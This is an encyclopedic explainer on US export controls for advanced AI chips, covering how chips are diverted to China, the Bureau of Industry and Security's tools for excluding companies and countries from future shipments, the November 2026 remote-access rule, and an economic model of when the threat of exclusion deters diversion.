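# Exclusion from future AI chip exports as a penalty on countries and companies

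## AI chips, export controls and diversion

Exclusion from future AI chip exports is a penalty for breaking export controls. When a government learns that chips under its controls have reached a forbidden buyer, it blocks further exports to the company responsible or to the country where that company operates. In practice, this is the US government, because American firms design the chips that AI developers most want. The forbidden buyer is usually Chinese.

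### From the designer to the data centre

An advanced AI chip is a processor built to do the many parallel calculations needed to train and run AI models. The best known are made by Nvidia and include the H100 and H200, from its Hopper generation, and the B200, from the newer Blackwell generation. A company that trains frontier models, meaning the most capable of their time, needs tens of thousands of these chips, mounted in servers and connected in a data centre. Whether a chip is controlled under US rules depends largely on its performance. The main measure, total processing performance, combines the number of operations a chip performs per second with the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia has designed weaker chips that fall below the limits, notably the H20 for Chinese customers.

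The United States has restricted sales of the strongest chips to China since October 2022. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), says the purpose is to limit Chinese companies' access to the computing power they need for military and civilian frontier models. However, Tang and Tran, in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), point out that the US government has never decided whether it wants to cap Chinese capability, slow its growth, or only influence the conditions under which it grows.

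Nvidia designs its chips and leaves the manufacturing to foundries such as TSMC in Taiwan. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that some customers buy from Nvidia directly, some from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo, and others through distributors and resellers. There are only a few large distributors, mainly TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow, and they rarely deal with the final customer. They usually sell through resellers, which are numerous, mostly small and spread around the world. A chip may therefore change hands four times before anyone uses it, and Nvidia may never have dealt with the firm that ends up owning it.

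### What US law reaches

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs and enforces the controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern exports of civilian goods that also have military uses. The EAR work mainly by requiring a government licence for certain exports. According to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, whether a sale needs a licence depends on the item's classification, the destination country, the end user and the end use, so the same server can require a licence for one buyer but not for another in the same city.

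BIS also announces in advance whether it will review licence applications under a "presumption of denial", which means applicants should expect a refusal, or under "case-by-case review", which leaves the outcome open. The Entity List names foreign parties to whom specified exports need a licence, which BIS often refuses. Country Group D:5 covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China (with Hong Kong), Russia and Iran. Macau is not in the group, so the chip rules name it separately.

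The EAR still apply to controlled chips after they leave the United States. The US government's phrase for this, which Avellar and Grunewald quote, is "the law follows the goods". A Malaysian reseller who ships a controlled chip on to China is making a "re-export" and needs a licence, just as an exporter in California would. The EAR also cover a sale from one firm to another inside Malaysia, which is called an "in-country transfer".

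The principle is harder to enforce abroad. Avellar and Grunewald explain that BIS can fine a foreign company on its own authority, but an arrest requires an indictment by the Justice Department and then extradition. Following a chip through a foreign company's books may be impractical unless that company's government cooperates. American sellers such as Nvidia and the server builders are liable for what a reseller does only if they had "knowledge" that it meant to divert the chips. Warning signs in a transaction create a duty to ask questions, and a seller may not protect itself by choosing not to look. But a seller that asked reasonable questions and got plausible lies in return is not liable.

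### The rules on sales to China in December 2026

BIS tightened the 2022 controls in October 2023 and extended them to the H20 in April 2025, but lifted the H20 restriction that July. The larger change came in December 2025, when President Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers. BIS put this into effect on 13 January 2026 with a rule that moved the H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The rule covers only chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 (ArentFox Schiff, *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*), which excludes the Blackwell generation.

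Tang and Tran list strict conditions for a licence. The applicant must certify that the sale will not materially delay American orders, and total shipments to China may not exceed half of the equivalent shipments to US users. The licensee must identify downstream users and prevent unauthorised resale or rental. The chips must also pass through a US testing laboratory on their way from Taiwan, which lets the government collect a 25 per cent tariff. The relaxation applies only to exports from the United States. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) says that re-exports, exports from abroad and transfers within China still face a presumption of denial, so a reseller in Singapore does not benefit from the new policy.

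Few of the AI chips approved for export to China shipped at first. According to documents that a House committee published, BIS approved over 879,000 chips from Nvidia and AMD in the six months to May 2026, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped". In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that H200 exports to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Beijing probably caused some of the delay. By early 2026 it was reportedly approving imports selectively and tying some approvals to purchases of Chinese chips.

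Sales then picked up. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. BIS may still license the H200 for China, but as of mid-November Nvidia had no plans to send it there.

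Separate rules cover Chinese companies that buy chips outside China. Since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the company is located. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration folded this requirement into its AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the scheme, which left exporters unsure whether the older requirement still applied. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, confirmed that the requirement remained in force.

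By then the doubt had lasted a year. Tolomia (2026), in *The U.S. is closing a loophole*, cites a single anonymous Reuters source in the chip supply chain who estimated that hundreds of thousands of chips had moved through the gap. Nvidia, however, said the Commerce Department had already informed it of the requirement by letter. In November 2026, BIS went further with a rule that added licence requirements for five more countries and for data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers.

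### Smuggling, intermediaries and remote access

Diversion means transferring chips, or the use of them, to a buyer, place or purpose that export rules forbid. The crudest method is smuggling, in which someone disguises the goods or their destination and ships them to China. In the Justice Department's Operation Gatekeeper case, prosecutors allege that a network exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips to mainland China and Hong Kong. According to Morrison Foerster, its members had the chips delivered to warehouses in the United States, relabeled them with an invented brand and declared them as "adapters".

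Other schemes disguise the buyer by placing the order through a company with an innocent name and address. This is often a shell company, which has little business of its own and exists to hide the real customer. Janford Realtor, a Florida firm with no legitimate role in the chip trade, allegedly ordered AI chips using fake contracts for customers in Malaysia and Thailand. ALX Solutions, a Californian company in a similar case, was founded 20 days after BIS began to require licences for the chips it later shipped.

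The sums can be far larger than in either of those cases. Prosecutors accuse people at Super Micro of steering $2.5 billion of servers to a single pass-through company in Southeast Asia. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, identifies the recipient as OBON, a Bangkok firm, and notes that so many servers would need more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, while Thailand has a few hundred megawatts in all. A Chinese company can also avoid bringing chips into China by having a subsidiary buy and run them abroad, in Malaysia for example. The May guidance addressed this arrangement.

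With remote access, a Chinese company rents chips over a network from a data centre outside China. Until the November rule, this was generally legal if neither the owner of the chips nor its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, so much of it was not diversion. Lawful rental can be hard to tell apart from smuggling, as the case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, shows. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025 and rented computing power to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. Grunewald reports that Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 and could not find about 50,000 of the chips. Nvidia later said that it had located "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

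### How many chips have reached China

The most careful public estimate is in *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch estimates that computing power equivalent to 660,000 H100 chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China. The median estimate for the number of actual chips is lower, about 466,000, because one Blackwell chip counts as more than one H100.

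Epoch estimated the figure in two ways. First, it added up the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this total to account for false or exaggerated allegations and chips that never arrived, and raised it to account for undetected schemes. Second, it multiplied the number of dealers in banned chips in China by the volume each one handles, using journalists' reports from the grey market. Simulations that repeatedly drew the uncertain inputs at random gave a median of about 530,000 for the first method and 700,000 for the second.

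The agreement is encouraging, but it is weaker than it appears because some of the same cases are used on both sides. The weakest input is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI uses a median of 25 per cent and a range of 10 to 80 per cent, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but nobody knows whether chip smuggling is detected at a similar rate.

An often-cited lower estimate of 140,000 chips is older and covers only 2024. Grunewald and Fist published it in June 2025 through the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025) gives the range as 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch's median estimate for 2024 is similar, at 169,000 chips, but Epoch estimates that the trade grew to 280,000 in 2025.

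Trade statistics provide evidence of smuggling that depends less on catching smugglers. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, interprets the gap as possible evidence of smuggling. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, go further and say that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. They base this partly on price, since servers that reach China from Malaysia and Indonesia now average $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary servers. But the customs category also includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell, so the data are consistent with large-scale smuggling but are a poor measure of its size.

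None of these figures includes chips rented through remote access. Grunewald thinks smuggling and remote access together probably supply almost half of China's AI computing power. The same article estimates that only about 40,000 licensed H200s had entered mainland China, but it appeared a week before Nvidia disclosed its $2.4 billion of sales.

### Why the leverage lies in future shipments

The United States is unlikely to recover many of the diverted chips. Selling them doesn't break Chinese law, so American officials can expect little help from Chinese authorities, and Avellar and Grunewald note that diverted computing power is hard to track, let alone reclaim. Nvidia has software that can report which country some of its newer chips are in, but the company says it cannot use the software to switch a chip off. Taking chips away is a drastic step even when they are held openly in a friendly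 country. When BIS confirmed in May 2026 that Chinese-headquartered firms abroad had needed licences all along, it told legitimate data centre operators that they could keep using the chips they already had "until further notice".

BIS can still refuse a buyer's next order, because it can require a licence for each new purchase of American chips. A data centre company has to buy again if it wants to expand or move to a newer generation, and Tang and Tran observed in early 2026 that American data centres were already retiring the H200. The supplier's leverage over a buyer therefore comes mostly from the chips it has not yet shipped.

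## The forms exclusion takes for companies and for countries

Exclusion is a penalty in which a government blocks some or all future exports to a company or country because of the target's past conduct. US law has no single penalty of that name, but BIS has several instruments that can serve the purpose. It can use most of them for other purposes too.

### How exclusion differs from other penalties and refusals

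Fines and prison terms punish past conduct but leave a buyer free to place its next order. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Penalties* gives the maximum for a criminal violation of the EAR as 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. BIS can also impose a civil fine without going to a criminal court. In January 2025 the maximum civil fine was $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. A civil fine can lead to a loss of exports, because BIS may make payment a condition of the company's export licences for up to two years.

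Unlike seizure or remote disabling, exclusion leaves the buyer's existing chips running, although some forms of it also cut off repairs, spare parts and software.

Exclusion is harder to separate from a refusal based only on predicted risk. By default, BIS refuses licences for Blackwell chips to buyers in China, including buyers that have never broken a rule. This is not a penalty, because better behaviour would not have prevented it. The distinction matters for deterrence because a company that expects to be refused whatever it does gains nothing by obeying.

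American regulations divide these measures differently, into "administrative sanctions", such as civil fines and ordinary denial orders, and "protective administrative measures". The protective group includes revoking a licence, issuing a temporary denial order and denying exports to someone with a criminal conviction, according to *Protective administrative measures* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. A measure's legal label therefore does not determine whether it is exclusion. Denial after a conviction is "protective" in law, but it cuts off future exports because of a proven crime.

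### Denial orders

A denial order bars a named party from taking part in exports of goods subject to the EAR. Nobody else may send it such goods, help it obtain them, or service the American equipment it already owns. Because the EAR cover ordinary American software and components as well as advanced chips, a denial order can disrupt much more of a company's business than its purchases of AI hardware.

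BIS normally has to prove a violation before it can issue a denial order. It sends the company a charging letter, and the company can contest the charges before an administrative law judge, an official who hears cases within the executive branch. BIS must prove its case by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the violation more likely than not took place. The judge recommends a decision, and the Under Secretary of Commerce who heads BIS makes the final one. The order usually lasts a fixed number of years. Most companies settle before a hearing, and the settlement may include a denial order.

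BIS can also agree to suspend a denial order. The company can then keep buying American goods as long as it follows the settlement, which may require it to pay a fine, submit to audits and commit no new violations. If it breaks those terms, BIS can activate the order without proving the original violations again, as it did to the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018. If the company complies until the probation period ends, the order never takes effect. Of all the measures against companies, this comes closest to an explicit threat of exclusion, because the company knows in advance what it must do and what it stands to lose.

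Anyone convicted of an export-control offence, or of certain related crimes, can lose export privileges for up to ten years from the date of conviction. BIS does not have to prove the offence again, because a court has already found guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The measure is therefore simple to apply to a convicted smuggler in the United States, but less useful against a foreign company whose managers never appear before an American court.

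In urgent cases, the Assistant Secretary of Commerce responsible for export enforcement can issue a temporary denial order at BIS's request before the company has had a chance to reply. The eCFR's *Temporary denials* requires BIS to show that the order is necessary in the public interest to prevent an "imminent violation". "Imminent" is broader here than in ordinary use. BIS may show either that a violation is about to happen or that future violations are likely because the conduct under investigation was, for example, deliberate or covert.

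A temporary order lasts up to 180 days, but BIS can ask for any number of renewals. If BIS can show a pattern of repeated violations, each renewal can last up to a year. BIS first issued a temporary denial order against the Russian airline Aeroflot in April 2022 and kept it in place for years. A company can oppose each renewal and can appeal at any time, but the order stays in force during the appeal. After an appeal, a judge has ten working days to recommend a decision, and the Under Secretary has five more to make it. BIS can also extend the order to "related persons", such as an affiliate of the company. They can appeal, but they have no right to oppose the order when BIS first seeks it or asks to renew it.

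### The Entity List and trusted-buyer status

An Entity List designation imposes a licence requirement, whereas a denial order imposes a ban. Each entry states which goods need a licence and how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will review applications. If an entry covers everything subject to the Export Administration Regulations and carries a presumption of denial, it has nearly the same practical effect as a denial order. A narrower entry may leave the company free to buy ordinary American goods. In either case, BIS allows almost no use of licence exceptions, the standing permissions that let exporters ship some controlled goods without applying for a licence.

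The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) shares these decisions with other agencies through the End-User Review Committee, which has members from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, the committee can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. An agency that loses a vote can take the matter to higher committees and finally to the President. A single agency can therefore keep a company on the list when all the others want to remove it, unless a higher committee or the President overrules it.

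The standard of proof for an Entity List designation is lower than for an ordinary denial order. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes it as "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company has been involved, is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. A designation can therefore be a penalty for diversion or a precaution against a company that has not yet diverted anything, depending on the reasons for the listing.

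A designation has no end date. The company can request removal in writing, and the committee reviews the list regularly, but the committee's decision on a request is final and the company cannot challenge it through BIS's ordinary appeal process. A company that has changed its conduct is therefore much less certain of regaining access than it would be under a denial order, which has a fixed term.

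The Bureau of Industry and Security can also withdraw trusted-buyer status, which the regulations call validated end-user authorisation. Exporters can ship approved goods to a buyer with this status without applying for a licence each time. As of December 2024, the bureau's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748* required a unanimous committee vote to grant the status but only a majority to remove it. If a buyer loses the status, exporters can still apply for individual licences to supply it, but its purchases become slower and less certain. Regaining the status takes another unanimous vote.

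The committee can withdraw the status without finding a violation. In August 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw it from the Chinese factories of Samsung and SK Hynix, two South Korean chipmakers, to close what it called a loophole. This was not exclusion, because BIS accused neither company of misconduct. Withdrawing the status from a data centre company because its chips had gone to a forbidden buyer would count as exclusion.

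### Licence requirements, country status and caps

BIS restricts exports to a country by amending its regulations, and has no procedure for bringing a case against a country. Congress has exempted export-control rules from most of the ordinary law on administrative procedure, so BIS does not have to hold a hearing, meet a standard of proof or collect comments before a restriction takes effect. Unless the rule includes an end date, the restriction lasts until BIS amends the regulations again.

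One option is to require a licence for chips going to the penalised country. The effect depends on how BIS reviews applications. A presumption of denial stops most trade. Under case-by-case review, honest buyers may still get chips, but they have to wait and disclose more about themselves, and BIS can turn down buyers it distrusts.

A heavier measure is to lower the country's status in the export-control system. The EAR sort countries into groups, which help determine what exporters can send without a licence. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule restored licence requirements for advanced chips going to Country Groups D:1 and D:4 as well as D:5. Group D:1 covers countries of national-security concern and D:4 those of missile-technology concern. If BIS moved a country into one of these groups, exporters would need a licence to send it advanced chips. They would also face restrictions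 on goods unrelated to AI, so the penalty would affect many companies that had never bought an AI chip.

BIS can also cap the quantity of chips a country may receive. The best-developed example is the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which divided the world into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies could obtain chips with few limits, while the D:5 countries and Macau remained largely shut out. Most other countries were in the middle tier, and each would have had a fixed allowance.

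The allowance was expressed in total processing performance (TPP), which BIS calculates by multiplying a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. Each middle-tier country would have received 790 million TPP in total from 2025 to 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. A government could have doubled its allowance by signing an agreement with the United States on export controls and technology security, and companies with trusted status could have received chips beyond that allowance.

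BIS would have applied these caps to every country in the tier, whatever its record on smuggling, so they were not a form of exclusion. But a cap could become a penalty if BIS lowered it after a violation. Its advantage over a ban is that BIS could reduce the allowance by a tenth or by half, depending on how serious the violation was. However, companies in the country compete for what remains of the allowance, so the reduction may deprive an honest buyer of chips without affecting the smuggler.

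The Trump administration dropped the rule just before most of its requirements were due to apply, so the idea was never tested. While the rule was still pending, Harithas (2025) warned that countries in the middle tier might respond together and chart a "Third Way". If so, a cap on many countries at once could unite governments that would have complied separately.

### What the November 2026 rule already requires

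The Trump administration's replacement is much narrower. BIS published it on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. Comments close on 19 January 2027. In the press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. This is unusual and suggests that officials outside BIS will also help decide how the government uses the rule's threats.

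Under one part of the rule, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that rents a "significant" amount of computing power to companies based in China, elsewhere in Country Group D:5 or in Macau. The threshold is an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000 across the chips involved, which about 760 H100s or 330 of the newer B200s would reach. A frontier developer needs far more chips than that, so the rule also covers much smaller customers.

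Operators cannot stay below the threshold just by dividing the work among several buildings. Morrison Foerster says the limit applies across "linked data centers", meaning facilities networked to share resources and operate as one. BIS will review licence applications case by case. Commercial recommender systems, such as the software that selects products for an online shop, are exempt from the requirement because BIS does not regard them as the same kind of security threat.

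The rule narrows a long-standing legal position without abandoning it entirely. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014. The new control applies to the chips and what their owner does with them. Under the EAR, a change in how someone uses a controlled item within a country can count as an in-country transfer. An operator in Malaysia may therefore need a licence when it takes on a large Chinese customer, even if its chips do not move.

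The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to obtain a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The bureau cites a higher-than-normal risk of diversion in all five countries. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser.

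Chips going to a company are exempt from this requirement if the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. The exemption depends on monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian, Japanese or European company operating there needs one for the same chips. The restriction falls hardest on the local firms that the host government is most likely to want to protect.

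### What the rule only threatens

Some data centres were already renting significant computing power to Chinese companies when the rule came out. They have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. The licence requirement is binding, but the penalty for ignoring it is still a threat that data centres will "face future export restrictions".

In the rule's clearest use of exclusion, BIS names the conduct it would penalize, sets a deadline and warns operators that they could lose access to later shipments. But the warning does not specify whether an operator would lose all American chips or only some, or for how long. A company deciding whether to give up a Chinese customer therefore has to guess how large the penalty would be.

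Operators may also dispute that they did anything wrong before November. Morrison Foerster describes some of BIS's statements about the legal status of earlier data centre projects as "contestable". The 90-day deadline would avoid part of that dispute if BIS penalised only operators who continued without a licence after February, because they would have had notice of the rule. Penalising the original rental contracts would punish conduct that many companies had reasonably believed to be lawful.

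The threat to governments is broader. BIS says in the rule that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion". The department "will consider" consequences including new licence requirements for advanced chips and a lower status in the export-control system. For foreign companies and individuals involved in the evasion, it raises the possibility of Entity List designations and temporary export prohibitions. It also mentions import restrictions, which would reduce what the country can sell to the United States but not its supply of chips, so they would be a penalty but not a form of exclusion.

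None of these consequences was in force against any country on the day BIS published the rule. The word "consider" also commits the department to very little. "Tolerate" could describe a government that protects smugglers or one that has too few inspectors to find them. A government with too few inspectors might want to cooperate and still fail, so a penalty for toleration would affect the two differently.

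### A hard case: the five-country licence requirement

Companies in Malaysia or Singapore could reasonably see the new licence requirement as a punishment. They have lost easier access to American chips after years of reported diversion through Southeast Asia. BIS also lists new licence requirements among the consequences for countries that tolerate evasion. If imposing the same requirement on a sixth country next year would be a punishment, it is unclear why it isn't one for these five now.

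The difference is that BIS said it selected the five countries because the risk of diversion there was unacceptable. It did not accuse their governments of tolerating evasion. A buyer in Thailand that has obeyed every rule needs a licence just like one with a bad record. The American exemption also suggests, though only weakly, that the restriction is meant to prevent diversion rather than to punish. BIS may consider American-owned data centres less likely to divert chips, but a government imposing a punishment might also spare its own companies to protect their business.

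Going by the reasons BIS has given, the five-country requirement is a precaution and falls outside the definition of exclusion. Past diversion alone does not make it a penalty, because almost any estimate of future risk relies on what happened before. An insurer that charges more in a neighbourhood with many burglaries is not punishing the residents. The requirement would be a penalty if it were tied to conduct that the target could have changed. That would require BIS to impose it because a government had failed to act against smugglers, or to offer to lift it once the government acted.

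Even so, the licence requirement makes exclusion easier. When exporters could ship to Malaysia without a licence, BIS had to amend the regulations or single out a company before it could stop a sale. Now it sees orders from companies without an American parent before the chips leave, and it can refuse a licence because the buyer's last shipment disappeared. Such a refusal would exclude the buyer without a denial order or a new entry on the Entity List.

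Using the licence requirement as a precaution also makes it less useful as a threat. BIS can still threaten other countries with it, but the threat means little to the five that already face it. To put more pressure on those five, BIS must review their applications more strictly or move to a heavier penalty, such as lowering their status. It could also promise to lift the requirement if their governments improve enforcement.

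### Proposals to make exclusion a standard penalty

BIS now decides case by case whether to exclude a company and which instrument to use. Some writers on AI security want the loss of future chips to become a regular consequence of diversion. The best-known proposal is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that governments should track advanced AI chips much as they track enriched uranium, and that the penalties for diverting chips should include a ban on future shipments.

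BIS already has the legal power to exclude companies. A denial order can stop all exports to a company, and an Entity List designation can come close. Making exclusion a standard penalty would make the consequences of a violation more predictable. A reseller considering a suspicious order could expect to lose its supply if BIS found out, whereas today it might reasonably hope for a fine or a settlement. BIS would also find it harder to make an exception for a large customer, which is useful when the customer or its American supplier is lobbying for one.

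The same rigidity would make mistakes more harmful, so a standard penalty needs a precise trigger. In the Megaspeed case, a ban that took effect as soon as Nvidia's audit failed to account for all the chips would have cut the company off, although Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of them. Waiting for proof of diversion would have avoided that risk, but Megaspeed could have kept buying throughout the investigation. As a compromise, BIS can use a temporary denial order to stop shipments for up to 180 days while it gathers evidence. It would still have to show that a violation was likely, and a gap in an inventory may not be enough.

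## When losing future chips outweighs the profit from diversion

A company tempted to divert chips can compare what it would earn from a forbidden sale with what it would lose if BIS found out and cut off its supply. Exclusion deters the company when the loss, multiplied by the chance of suffering it, is larger than the gain. Economists have applied the same reasoning to crime, shoddy goods and unpaid debts.

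### The calculation

Diversion does not pay when

G < q × [F + (1 − s) × π × (d + d² + … + dᴸ)]

- G is the one-off gain from diversion, over and above what the company would have earned from the same chips lawfully.
- q is the chance that the government catches the company and excludes it.
- F is the fine.
- s is the share of the lost business that the company can replace, for example with another supplier's chips.
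- π is the yearly profit the company expects from licensed chips it has not yet received. Profit from chips it already owns does not count, because exclusion leaves those running.
- d is the yearly discount factor, meaning the value today of a dollar that arrives in a year.
- L is the number of years the exclusion lasts.

A hypothetical cloud company expects future licensed chips to earn it $40 million a year, but it could make $50 million at once by diverting one shipment. It faces no fine, could not replace any of the business it would lose through exclusion, and values next year's dollar at 90 cents. If BIS excluded it for three years, it would lose $40 million × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729), or $97.6 million in today's money. The company would therefore expect to profit from diversion if it thought BIS had less than about a 51 per cent chance ($50 million ÷ $97.6 million) of catching and excluding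 it.

Permanent exclusion would deter the company much more easily. The discount factors would then add up to 9, which raises the loss to $360 million, so q only has to exceed about 14 per cent.

Other changes to the example can strengthen or remove the deterrent. In every row below, the gain is still $50 million and there is no fine.

| Situation | Loss from exclusion | q must exceed |
|---|---|---|
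| Three-year exclusion | $97.6 million | 51% |
| Permanent exclusion | $360 million | 14% |
| Three years, and a new chip generation raises π to $60 million | $146.3 million | 34% |
| Three years, starting two years late because the investigation is slow | $79.0 million | 63% |
| Three years, and the company can replace half the lost business | $48.8 million | No value is enough |
| Three years, but the company plans to leave the business after one | $36.0 million | No value is enough |
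| Permanent, but the company is short of cash and d is 0.5 | $40.0 million | No value is enough |
| Any length, for a shell company with no lawful chip business | $0 | No value is enough |

In the last four rows, the company would divert the chips even if it were certain that BIS would catch it. The shell company is the extreme case because it expects no later profit from licensed chips, so π is zero and exclusion takes nothing from it. Only a fine, a prison sentence or the loss of the goods could deter the people behind it.

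Nobody knows the real value of q. Epoch AI's median guess was that the authorities detect 25 per cent of smuggling, and q must be lower than the detection rate if BIS does not exclude everyone it catches. Even if q were 25 per cent, a three-year exclusion would not deter the invented company, and BIS would have to exclude it for at least eight years.

### Crime, reputation and debt

The formula's basic structure comes from Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which treated an offender as someone who compares the expected gain from a crime with the expected punishment. On this view, a government can make up for a low chance of detection with a heavier penalty. That matters for chip controls because there are few inspectors, and BIS can lengthen an exclusion using few of its own resources.

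However, a longer exclusion can only partly make up for a lower chance of exclusion. Extending the invented company's exclusion from three years to six raises its loss by only 73 per cent, because the later years are worth less today, while doubling the chance of exclusion doubles the expected loss. The formula also assumes that the company is indifferent to risk. Becker pointed out that offenders who respond more to the likelihood of punishment than to its severity must like taking risks. Some chip smugglers may well fit that description, and a small chance of a long exclusion would do little to stop them.

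Becker's offender faces a court, but Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler, in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), asked what keeps a seller honest when no court will step in. Their seller could make a quick profit by passing off poor goods as good ones, but its customers would then stop buying. It stays honest only if it earns more from repeat business than it would from cheating once. The price therefore has to be above cost, because a seller that only breaks even loses nothing when its customers leave.

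The same holds for companies that buy chips. A reseller in a crowded market may earn so little on each lawful sale that losing its supply would hardly matter. At a 5 per cent margin, it would make $27,500 on a $550,000 server. A government could make exclusion a stronger deterrent to such a firm by making lawful access more profitable, for instance by giving companies with clean records faster licences or larger allocations.

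In *Debt with Potential Repudiation* (1981), Jonathan Eaton and Mark Gersovitz applied a similar argument to governments that borrow abroad. Lenders can rarely seize a country's property, but they can refuse to lend to it again. The country repays as long as future credit is worth more than the money it would save by defaulting. Because a large enough debt would make default worthwhile, lenders limit how much they lend. The equivalent for chips is a limit on how many a buyer can receive before someone checks what it did with the last shipment.

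### Stockpiling before the cut-off

Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff raised a serious objection to the debt argument in *Sovereign Debt* (1989). A country values foreign credit because it can borrow in bad years, but it could stop repaying its debts, invest the money abroad and draw on those savings instead. If foreign banks and insurers still accept its money, losing access to loans does it little or no harm. Lenders who foresee this will not lend unless they can threaten something more, such as interference with the country's trade.

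A chip buyer could try the same thing by stockpiling chips before it diverts any. Suppose the invented company has stored enough to cover its first year of exclusion. Leaving aside the cost of buying early, a three-year exclusion now costs it $61.6 million, and q has to exceed 81 per cent. If it has stored two years' supply, the loss falls to $29.2 million and a three-year exclusion can't deter it at all. But if exclusion is permanent, two years' supply only raises the required q from 14 to 17 per cent. Stockpiling therefore protects a buyer much better against a short exclusion than against a long one.

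Chips are also worse to hoard than money. Savings earn interest, while a stored chip earns nothing and loses value when the next generation arrives. Extra chips are hard to get when demand exceeds supply, and a denial order would cut off repairs and parts for the stored ones. Bulow and Rogoff's objection is strongest for a company that needs a fixed amount of computing power for a few years and does not mind falling behind.

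### What a diverted server is worth

Prices in China give some idea of G. The most useful product to follow is a server built around Nvidia's B300, an advanced Blackwell chip. The server normally holds eight B300s and costs about $550,000 in the United States. According to The Next Web (2026), which cited Reuters, its price in China rose from about 4 million yuan in late 2025 to 7 million yuan, or $1 million, by the end of April 2026. At the same exchange rate, the earlier price was about $570,000, barely above the US list price. Smuggling was already extensive in late 2025, which suggests that smugglers paid less than the list price or accepted thin margins.

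The premium then grew quickly. In June, Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, citing the Financial Times, put the price at more than 8 million yuan. By 10 October, sellers in Shenzhen were asking more than 17 million yuan, or about $2.5 million, according to *倒卖B300* (2026) in the business magazine Caijing (财经杂志). A month later, Downing's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (2026) put the price at $2.8 million. At the end of November, Ferreira's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (2026) reported prices of up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American level.

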